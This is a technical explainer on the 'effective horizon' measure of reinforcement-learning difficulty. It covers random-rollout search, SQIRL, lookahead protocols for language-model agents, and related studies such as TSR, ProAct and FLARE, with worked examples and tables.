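The network doesn't need to see the same state twice, because it can estimate the value of a new state from similar ones.

The stochastic effective horizon no longer refers to a particular algorithm. After scaling the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, let $\Delta_k$ be the smallest action gap in any state at any step, measured with $Q^k$. Then

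$$\bar H = \min_k \bar H_k, \qquad \bar H_k = k + \log_A \frac{1}{\Delta_k^2},$$

with $\bar H_k$ infinite if the environment isn't k-QVI-solvable. On the ordinary ten-wheel lock, $\bar H_k$ is 19 for $k=1$ and falls to 10 for $k=10$. The value for $k=1$ is much higher than in the original definition because squaring such a tiny gap overstates how many rollouts are needed when successes are rare.

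Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of samples SQIRL needs is also exponential only in this horizon, provided the network predicts well on situations like those in its training data. Their bound has an extra factor of roughly $Td/\epsilon$ compared with GORP's, where $d$ describes the complexity of the functions the network can learn and $\epsilon$ is how far below the optimum the final policy may fall.

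The experiments used random versions of the BRIDGE environments, in which each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of these environments, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the optimal return. With five million steps, PPO solved 96 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve. Its training times had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while the correlation between PPO's and DQN's was only 0.48.

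These results suggest that limited lookahead from random play is often enough even when the environment is random. They are less direct than the results for deterministic environments, because they compare PPO with SQIRL instead of with a calculated $\bar H$. SQIRL also had an advantage, because the researchers tried every $k$ from 1 to 5 and searched for the smallest $m$ that worked in each environment, but tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. They present SQIRL as a way to understand deep reinforcement learning, not as a practical replacement for it.

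### Limits and later work

Calculating $H$ exactly requires a table of every state, action and reward, which is difficult to build for a minute of an Atari game and impossible for the full game. Laidlaw and colleagues could only test full-length games indirectly, by running GORP with $k=1$ on seven of them, with episodes of up to 27,000 steps. GORP did better than both PPO and DQN on two games and better than one of them on another three. In the version with random actions, SQIRL did better than both algorithms on three of six full-length games and worse than both on two. These results are reasonable evidence that random rollouts remain useful in longer games, but they don't give a value of $H$ for any of them.

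The effective horizon also doesn't account for generalization, which is the ability to apply what worked in one state to similar states. Suppose a corridor has 20 locked doors, all with the same three-digit code, and the agent earns a point for each door. GORP has to find the code again at every door. A neural network could learn it at the first door and reuse it, but $H$ is about 3 either way. SQIRL's network generalizes between states, but $\bar H$ still doesn't reflect this benefit.

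Comparing values of $H$ between environments can also be misleading, because the unit depends on the number of actions. With three actions, an effective horizon of 10.2 means that $A^H$ is about 74,000. With 18 actions, the most in any BRIDGE environment, $A^H$ is about six trillion.

Both BRIDGE studies date from 2023, come from overlapping groups of authors at Berkeley, and use the same 155 environments, so they aren't independent tests. Karwowski and Douglas approach the measure differently, by studying policies that choose actions based on which ones usually led to success under some earlier policy. Such a policy can be incoherent, meaning that it evaluates an action as if the earlier policy would make all the later choices. In the mountain race, it takes the ridge only 40% of the time because random choices at the fork would often lead into the chasm, even though the policy itself would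 choose correctly there.

Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining a policy on its own actions reduces incoherence and improves its return, and they relate this to the effective horizon. Each round of retraining lets the policy account for one more of its own improved choices, much like a step of Q-value iteration, so a task that needs a large $k$ might need more rounds before the first action improves. This connection is theoretical and isn't a test of whether $H$ predicts how long PPO takes to learn.

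### Other meanings of the term

Researchers also use "effective horizon" for $1/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that reduces a reward's weight for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this horizon is 100 steps. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) calls the same quantity the "foraging horizon". It describes how far ahead rewards still count, and the researcher usually chooses it. In the BRIDGE experiments, PPO and DQN used $\gamma = 0.99$ on all the gridworlds, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ was 100 regardless of difficulty. But $H$ was below 1.64 for the gridworld with the green square.

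The effective horizon can also mean the number of decisions left after merging several actions into one. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2026 ICML paper, uses the terms "effective steps" and "horizon reduction" for this. It compared tasks that had the same rules and required the same kind of reasoning but took different numbers of actions. Greater length alone made training unstable. Letting the agent use actions that bundle several steps, or dividing the goal into subgoals, made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Models trained with shorter horizons also did better on longer versions of the tasks.

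Merging actions reduces $T$ but can increase $A$, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of search. Replacing the ordinary lock's ten wheels with five wheels of 100 positions each halves the number of decisions and lowers $H$ from about 10 to about 5, but there are still ten billion combinations. Merging helps much more if it also removes useless options. If only ten of the 100 positions on each new wheel are ever part of a correct combination, and the agent can choose only among those, the number of combinations falls to 100,000.

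## Measuring lookahead with a language model as the base policy

GORP, the search algorithm used to define the effective horizon, accepts any policy for its rollouts, not only a random one. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it with pre-trained policies in 82 of the BRIDGE environments. They started PPO from a policy trained on either human play or a similar environment, recalculated their bounds using rollouts from that policy, and compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change.

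They report that the predictions were accurate, though they also call their much rougher predictions about reward shaping accurate. Most of the rival formulas could not have done well in this comparison. The formulas for the worst case, the planning window and systematic exploration don't depend on the starting policy, so they predict no change. The formula for random exploration does depend on it, but its predictions were far off.

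These policies chose among at most 18 actions, and tables of every state gave their exact values. A language-model agent can type any command, nobody has a table of its states, and a single rollout may take minutes. There appears to be no published value of $H$ for a language-model agent that works on software, but most of the definition still applies, so we can describe how to measure it.

### An adapted protocol

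The following procedure is a proposal, not an established method. The language model replaces the random policy, a few distinct actions sampled from the model replace the full set of actions, and the return is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. At a chosen point in a run:

1. Sample actions from the model, group those that have the same effect, and keep $n$ distinct candidates.
2. For $k=1$, force each candidate in turn and let the model finish the task $m$ times. Choose the candidate with the highest success rate.
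3. For $k=2$, force each candidate again, sample $n$ distinct next actions from the situation that follows, and run $m$ rollouts after each of those. Score each first action by its best continuation.
4. Search one action deeper each time, until the chosen first action stops changing.

The lookahead depth is the smallest $k$ whose choice agrees with every deeper search. In symbols, $\hat Q^1(h,a)$ is the share of the $m$ rollouts that succeed, and

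$$\hat Q^{k+1}(h,a) = \max_{a' \in C(h')} \hat Q^k(h', a'),$$

where $h'$ is the prefix after action $a$ and the environment's reply, and $C(h')$ is the set of candidates sampled there. If the reply can vary, one has to find the best next action for each of several replies and average the results. Taking the best reply as well would give the action credit for luck.

Each decision takes $n^k m$ rollouts. With $n=5$ candidates and $m=20$ rollouts per sequence, that is 100 rollouts at $k=1$, 500 at $k=2$ and 2,500 at $k=3$. Given the compute each rollout takes, this is practical at a few chosen points but not at every step of a run.

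The stopping rule can fail. On the lock that gives a reward of 0.75 for one wrong first digit, the same wrong choice persists up to $k=9$. Laidlaw and colleagues could compare each choice with the optimal policy from their tables, but most software tasks have no known optimal policy. Reporting that the choice didn't change up to $k=3$ is therefore safer than reporting that $k$ is 1.

Noise also makes deeper searches look better, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose an action has five continuations that each succeed 40% of the time. The highest of their five scores averages 0.65 with five rollouts per continuation, and about 0.47 even with 64. An action with more continuations, or with less certain ones, can score highest at $k=2$ for this reason alone. As with pivotal steps, the remedy is to choose the best sequence with one batch of rollouts and measure it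 with another.

For a single decision, the equivalent of the effective horizon is $k + \log_n m$, using whichever $k$ needs the fewest rollouts. But the researcher now chooses $n$, the number of candidates. If finding the right decision takes 100 rollouts in total, the equivalent horizon is 2.9 with five candidates and 2.0 with ten, so the total number of rollouts is easier to compare between studies.

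### How competence shortens the horizon

Consider a task of 50 steps, each with one right action among ten, where any error is fatal. Let $p$ be the chance that the base policy completes the remaining 49 steps after a right first action. The right action then has a value of $p$ and the wrong ones have a value of zero, so the action gap is also $p$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the effective horizon becomes

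$$H \approx 1 + \log_{10} \frac{p \times 1}{p^2} = 1 + \log_{10} \frac{1}{p}.$$

A random policy has $p = 10^{-49}$, so $H$ is about 50. A policy that is right 95% of the time at each step has $p = 0.95^{49}$, or about 0.081, so $H$ is about 2.1.

| Chance of the right action at each step | Success from the start | Rollouts per success after the right first action | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random) | $10^{-50}$ | $10^{49}$ | 50 |
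| 50% | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ | 560 trillion | 15.8 |
| 80% | 0.000014 | 56,000 | 5.7 |
| 95% | 0.077 | 12 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 0.61 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Including the constants and logarithms doesn't change the result much. For the 95% policy, the bound for single-goal tasks is then $H \leq 2.8$. This corresponds to about 57 rollouts for each of the ten actions, or 570 per decision.

The task and the depth needed in principle, which is 1, are the same in every row. Only the number of rollouts changes. A low $H$ for a language model may therefore mean that the task is easy to search or that the model is good at it. Telling these apart requires measuring the same task with more than one base policy.

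$H$ also grows more slowly with task length when the policy is more competent. For the random policy, each additional step adds 1 to $H$. For the 95% policy, adding 1 takes about 45 steps, because each step multiplies the chance of success by 0.95 instead of 0.1.

A policy can have high average accuracy and still have a weak step. If the policy is right 95% of the time at every step except one later step, where it is right 1% of the time, $H$ rises from 2.1 to 4.1, but average accuracy falls by only about two percentage points. Once the agent is past the weak step, the search takes little compute again, so measurements at several points in the run would show roughly where the problem is.

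### A choice that needs two steps of search

In the 50-step task, a better policy reduces the number of rollouts, but $k$ stays at 1. In other tasks, the policy's ability determines whether a search with $k=1$ picks the right action.

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, Safe and Setup. Safe has two continuations, which succeed 50% and 30% of the time. The base policy takes each half the time, so Safe succeeds 40% of the time. After Setup, the agent can make a right move, which always leads to success, or a wrong one, which leads to success 20% of the time. Assume these chances depend on something the agent can't influence, such as an unreliable server, so better choices later wouldn't improve them.

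With good play, Setup always succeeds and Safe succeeds at most half the time, so Setup is clearly better. But if the base policy finds the right move with probability $q$, a search with $k=1$ gives Setup a value of

$$Q^1(\text{Setup}) = q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8q.$$

This exceeds 0.40 only if $q$ is above 25%. If the policy finds the right move 10% of the time, Setup scores 0.28 and the search picks Safe. With more rollouts, the search makes this wrong choice more consistently. A search with $k=2$ tries the right move separately, scores it 1.0, and picks Setup.

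| Base policy finds the right move | Value of Setup at $k=1$ | Choice at $k=1$ | Rollouts per action for 95% reliability at $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | Safe | no number is enough |
| 25% | 0.40 | tie | no number is enough |
| 30% | 0.44 | Setup | about 820 |
| 50% | 0.60 | Setup | about 32 |
| 90% | 0.92 | Setup | about 3 |

At 30%, a search with $k=1$ picks the right action in principle, but it has to distinguish 0.44 from 0.40. This takes about 820 rollouts per action, or 1,640 in total. With only 100 rollouts per action, the search picks Setup about 72% of the time. At $k=2$, about five rollouts per sequence are enough, because the right move always succeeds and the better continuation of Safe has only a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row. For the four sequences, that makes 20 rollouts. (The figures for $k=1$ use the normal approximation, which is rough for very small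 numbers.)

The search with $k=2$ also needs the right move among its candidates. If the model proposes that move 30% of the time, nine samples include it with a probability of about 96%. At 10%, reaching the same probability takes around 30 samples. Each sample is a single action, so it takes much less compute than a full rollout.

The assumption about the server affects how much the choice of action matters. If the agent searches at every step of a deterministic task with a single goal, any action that leaves the goal reachable is good enough, because a later search can still find the way. The previous section's result that $k=1$ is sufficient for such tasks still applies if the model gives every action some probability. As $k$ grows, all actions that leave the goal reachable eventually score 1, so ties should count as no change. But if the agent searches at only one step and then finishes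 without searching, the choice among these actions matters even in a deterministic task, because some can give it a better chance of reaching the goal.

### Pivotal steps and deep steps

The example also shows why searching for pivotal steps can't replace measuring depth. Suppose the base policy chooses Safe and Setup equally often and finds the right move after Setup 10% of the time. Its success probability is 0.40 after Safe and 0.28 after Setup, so it averages 0.34 before the choice. Choosing Setup therefore lowers the success probability and choosing Safe raises it, even though Setup is the right action.

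Neither change is large enough to be pivotal at a threshold of 0.2. The pivotal step comes one action later, when the right move raises $V$ from 0.28 to 1.0. But a shallow search can easily identify that move, because it only has to compare 1.0 with 0.2. The step that requires depth is therefore not the pivotal one.

| Step | Change in $V$ | Pivotal at 0.2 | Depth $k$ in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
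| One correct item on the checklist | +0.01 | no | 1 |
| Choosing the complete backup | +0.45 | yes | 1 |
| Choosing Setup | −0.06 | no | 2 |
| Making the right move after Setup | +0.72 | yes | 1 |
| Choosing Setup when Safe is worth 0.60 and is the usual choice | −0.29 | yes | 2 |

In the last row, the continuations of Safe succeed 70% and 50% of the time, and the base policy chooses Safe 90% of the time. Setup is still the right action because its best continuation always succeeds. A search for pivotal steps would find Setup but list it as a serious mistake.

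This affects training as well as measurement. Rewarding every action that raises $V$ would teach the agent to choose Safe. If the agent meanwhile learned to find the right move more than 25% of the time, the sign of the reward would reverse, and the method would start to favour Setup. But an agent that rarely chooses Setup gets little practice at what comes after it, so this may take a long time.

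One could measure how often the two properties coincide by comparing $k=1$, 2 and 3 at the pivotal steps of real runs. The comparison should also include the two or three steps before each pivotal step, since an action like Setup comes earlier than the jump it makes possible, and some randomly chosen steps as a control. With four candidate actions at each step of a sequence and 16 rollouts per sequence, the three searches take 64, 256 and 1,024 rollouts, or 1,344 in total for each step tested.

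If the environment is deterministic, the shallower scores can also be computed from the deepest batch by averaging the scores of the continuations, weighted by how often the model proposes each one, instead of taking the best. In the example with $q$ at 30%, the continuations of Setup score 1.0 and 0.2, so the weighted average is 0.44, the same as at $k=1$. This works only if the candidates include nearly everything the model would do at that point.

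When a deeper search chooses a different action, one can measure how much this changes the success rate by forcing the best sequence found at each depth and running new rollouts from its end. Setup followed by the right move succeeds every time, and Safe followed by its better continuation succeeds half the time, so the deeper search raises the success rate by 0.50. If $k=1$ and $k=3$ choose different actions but their best sequences do equally well, the choice between them doesn't matter.

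If most pivotal steps have a depth of 1, agents could improve a lot by comparing a few candidate actions, without searching deeper. If the choice often changes at $k=2$ or $k=3$, good actions look worse than they are because the agents follow them up poorly.

### Greedy search, lookahead and beam search in training

*TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest published comparison. It uses search to select the runs a language model trains on, then tests the trained model without search. One of its experiments is close to the adapted protocol because it scores each candidate action by letting the model finish the task several times and averaging the final rewards.

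Qwen2.5-3B was trained on two tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it, and each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. In WebShop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description. Training and test runs had at most five turns in FrozenLake and ten in WebShop.

| How the researchers chose the training runs | Success, FrozenLake | Success, WebShop |
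|---|---|---|
| No search | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Best 16 of 32 finished runs | 51.0% | 73.3% |
| Greedy: keep the best-scoring action at each turn | 57.0% | 79.2% |
| Lookahead: try short sequences before choosing | 58.0% | 80.0% |
| Beam: keep several partial runs at each turn | 59.1% | 82.9% |

Greedy search corresponds roughly to $k=1$. It improved on training without search by 8.3 points in FrozenLake and 8.9 in WebShop. Lookahead added only 1.0 and 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance, because the figures average three training runs per method and the runs varied by a little over a point. Beam search beat greedy search by 2.1 and 3.7 points, but the researchers did not match the methods that use rollouts for compute, so part of this advantage may come from extra rollouts.

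A second comparison in the same paper suggests that the rollouts mattered more than search depth. When Djuhera and colleagues scored partial runs only by the reward collected so far, which is nearly always zero before the end, lookahead reached 52.7% in FrozenLake and 75.4% in WebShop. Continuing the runs to the end of the task raised these scores by 5.3 and 4.6 points, several times the difference between greedy search and lookahead. This fits the distinction between the effective horizon and the planning window, which ignores everything after the search ends. However, the rollouts to the end again used more compute, which may explain part of the gain.

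Choosing from four times as many complete runs, without search, raised success to only 49.8% in FrozenLake and 72.8% in WebShop. So choosing between actions during a run seems to help more than choosing between finished runs.

None of this measures $k$, because the percentages were measured after training, and a better search doesn't necessarily produce a better-trained model. In a version of the FrozenLake experiment with hand-designed scores, the trained model's success rate was 60.7% with two partial runs in the beam, 53.8% with 20 and 45.1% with 30. Djuhera and colleagues attribute the decline to selected runs that were too unlike what the model would do on its own for it to learn from them properly. A fair test of lookahead would measure the search's choices directly, before any training, on tasks longer than ten turns.

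### A random player as the critic

In *ProAct*, Yu and colleagues scored a language model's moves in 2048 and Sokoban by how well a random player did afterwards. This amounts to a search with $k=1$ in which the model proposes the actions and the random player finishes the rollouts.

In 2048, where the player merges numbered tiles and earns points throughout, training with ten rollouts per value estimate did worse than training on immediate rewards alone, while training with 100 and 1,000 did better. In Sokoban, by contrast, ten rollouts gave better results than 100 or 1,000, and rollouts of at most five steps did better than rollouts of ten or 20.

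Yu and colleagues explain that a random player rarely solves a Sokoban level, so averaging over many rollouts dilutes the few successes and makes the values of different moves nearly equal. This can't be the whole explanation, because more rollouts reduce the noise in each average but don't change the expected difference between two moves, and the training method rescales the differences within each group of moves anyway.

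The random player's values may also rank some moves wrongly, in which case more rollouts would make the training follow that wrong ranking more closely. If only one of ten follow-up moves to Setup worked, a random player would find it 10% of the time, and a search with $k=1$ would pick Safe with high confidence. Sokoban has many positions like this, since one careless push can leave a box stuck in a corner. The study did not test this explanation, but one could check whether the preferred moves change when the language model finishes the rollouts.

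### Choosing by how an action looks

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* is sometimes the opposite case, because its simplest strategy uses no rollouts at all. Wang and colleagues find that choosing one step at a time fails when consequences are delayed. By this they mean choosing the action with the best local score, such as how relevant a link in a knowledge graph looks to the question. They compared four strategies:

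| Strategy | Takes a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovers after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best local score | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search on local scores | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Wang and colleagues propose FLARE, which explores sequences up to three actions long and has a language model compare where they lead. It uses those comparisons to score the first action, takes that action, and then plans again. Beam search fell into traps more often than the simplest strategy, so keeping more options doesn't help if the scores that rank them are misleading. Wang and colleagues also prove that for any beam width, there is an environment in which beam search discards the best path after the first step.

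They extend the argument to lookahead that ignores all rewards after $k$ steps. For tasks of $T$ steps, they construct environments in which it falls short of the best possible return by at least

$$R_{\max} \left\lfloor \frac{T-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward at any single step. With $T=50$, this is 24 times the largest reward for $k=1$ and still 12 times for $k=3$.

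This result concerns searches that stop early, so it doesn't show that $k=1$ fails when rollouts continue to the end. In the backup example, a three-step search that scores only those three steps would not detect the missing table, while rollouts to the end usually would. Delayed consequences are therefore a good reason to use rollouts, but they don't necessarily call for a deeper search.

The experiments also suggest that training can partly replace search. On ALFWorld, the text game about household tasks, an agent that alternated reasoning and action without search completed 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting but did no explicit search, reached 77.4%. The 0.4-point difference is weak support for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that coherent long-horizon behaviour requires explicit planning. We would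 expect such a small difference if training made the agent follow up on its own actions reliably enough to need less search.

### Actions the model never proposes

GORP tries every possible action, while the adapted protocol tries only those that the model proposes. If the right action isn't among the candidates, searching deeper or running more rollouts won't find it. If every candidate leads to failure, all the scores are zero at every depth, so the choice never changes and the protocol reports a depth of 1, which can look reassuring. One should record such a point as unresolved.

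If a model proposes the right action 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that 20 samples will all miss it. An action with a probability of 1% needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Sampling actions at a higher temperature may produce rarer ones, but the rollouts should use the original temperature, because changing it there would change the base policy.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study this limit mathematically. They consider a base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that answers prompts, and a target policy $\pi^*$ that earns as much reward as possible minus a penalty for departing from the base model. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any response $y$ to any prompt $x$:

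$$C = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

$C$ is roughly the number of responses one has to sample from the base model to get a good one. In the 50-step task, ignoring the penalty, $C$ is about 13 for the policy that has a 95% chance of being right at each step and $10^{50}$ for the random policy.

Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs a number of samples on the order of at least

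$$\min\left\{C,\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is now the highest reward for a response and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The second term matters because a strong penalty keeps the target close to the base model, so there is less to find. Good coverage isn't necessary for learning from few reward measurements, but it is necessary for doing so with a reasonable amount of computation. A clever exploration strategy can therefore reduce the number of times one has to run the checker without removing the need to sample the right response.

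Returning to the middle of a response can help. Foster and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, the computation needed can depend on how well the model covers each token instead of the whole response. At each step of the 50-step task, the corresponding ratio is only 1.05 for the 95% policy and 10 for the random one. The additional assumptions matter, because a random player on the combination lock covers each digit just as well and still needs billions of attempts. The theory also uses a simple class of models and doesn't specifically address agents with tools.

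So far, the evidence on how often language models lack the right action comes mainly from written reasoning. In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They gave both versions of Qwen2.5-7B the same number of attempts at Math500, a set of competition questions, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. With up to four attempts, the trained version solved more questions under all 24 sampling methods. With 16 attempts, the base version solved at least as many as the trained version under 13 of them.

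When Sun and colleagues let the base model use various kinds of search, its best results matched or exceeded the trained model's at every budget. Choosing the best of many methods after seeing the results favours the base model, so they also fitted a simple rule for how many attempts the base model needs. The rule predicted the results after training with an average error of about 4.4 percentage points on the benchmarks used to fit it and about 5.0 points on four others.

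They conclude that, under this training recipe, much of the improvement comes from more often sampling good solutions, many of which the base model could already reach. In the Safe and Setup example, training would mostly raise $q$ rather than add a new move. They limit the claim to the recipe and models they tested, and cite other work in which models trained for longer solved problems that the base model did not solve even with many attempts. Agents may also differ from models that answer maths questions, because a useful command can depend on a tool or file that the model has never encountered.

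To test whether an agent's failure comes from its proposals or its lookahead, a person or a stronger model can suggest additional actions and the original model can finish the rollouts. Suppose the agent in the backup task always restores the incomplete backup. Its own candidates would all score 0.05, while restoring the complete backup, once suggested, would score 0.95 at $k=1$, so the agent would need better candidates rather than deeper search.

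A low score for a suggested action is harder to interpret, because the action may be bad or the agent may not know how to follow it up. If the agent never finds the right move after Setup, Setup scores 0.20 at $k=1$ and at every greater depth, as long as the agent supplies all the later candidates. Measuring what Setup is worth then requires suggesting the next move as well.
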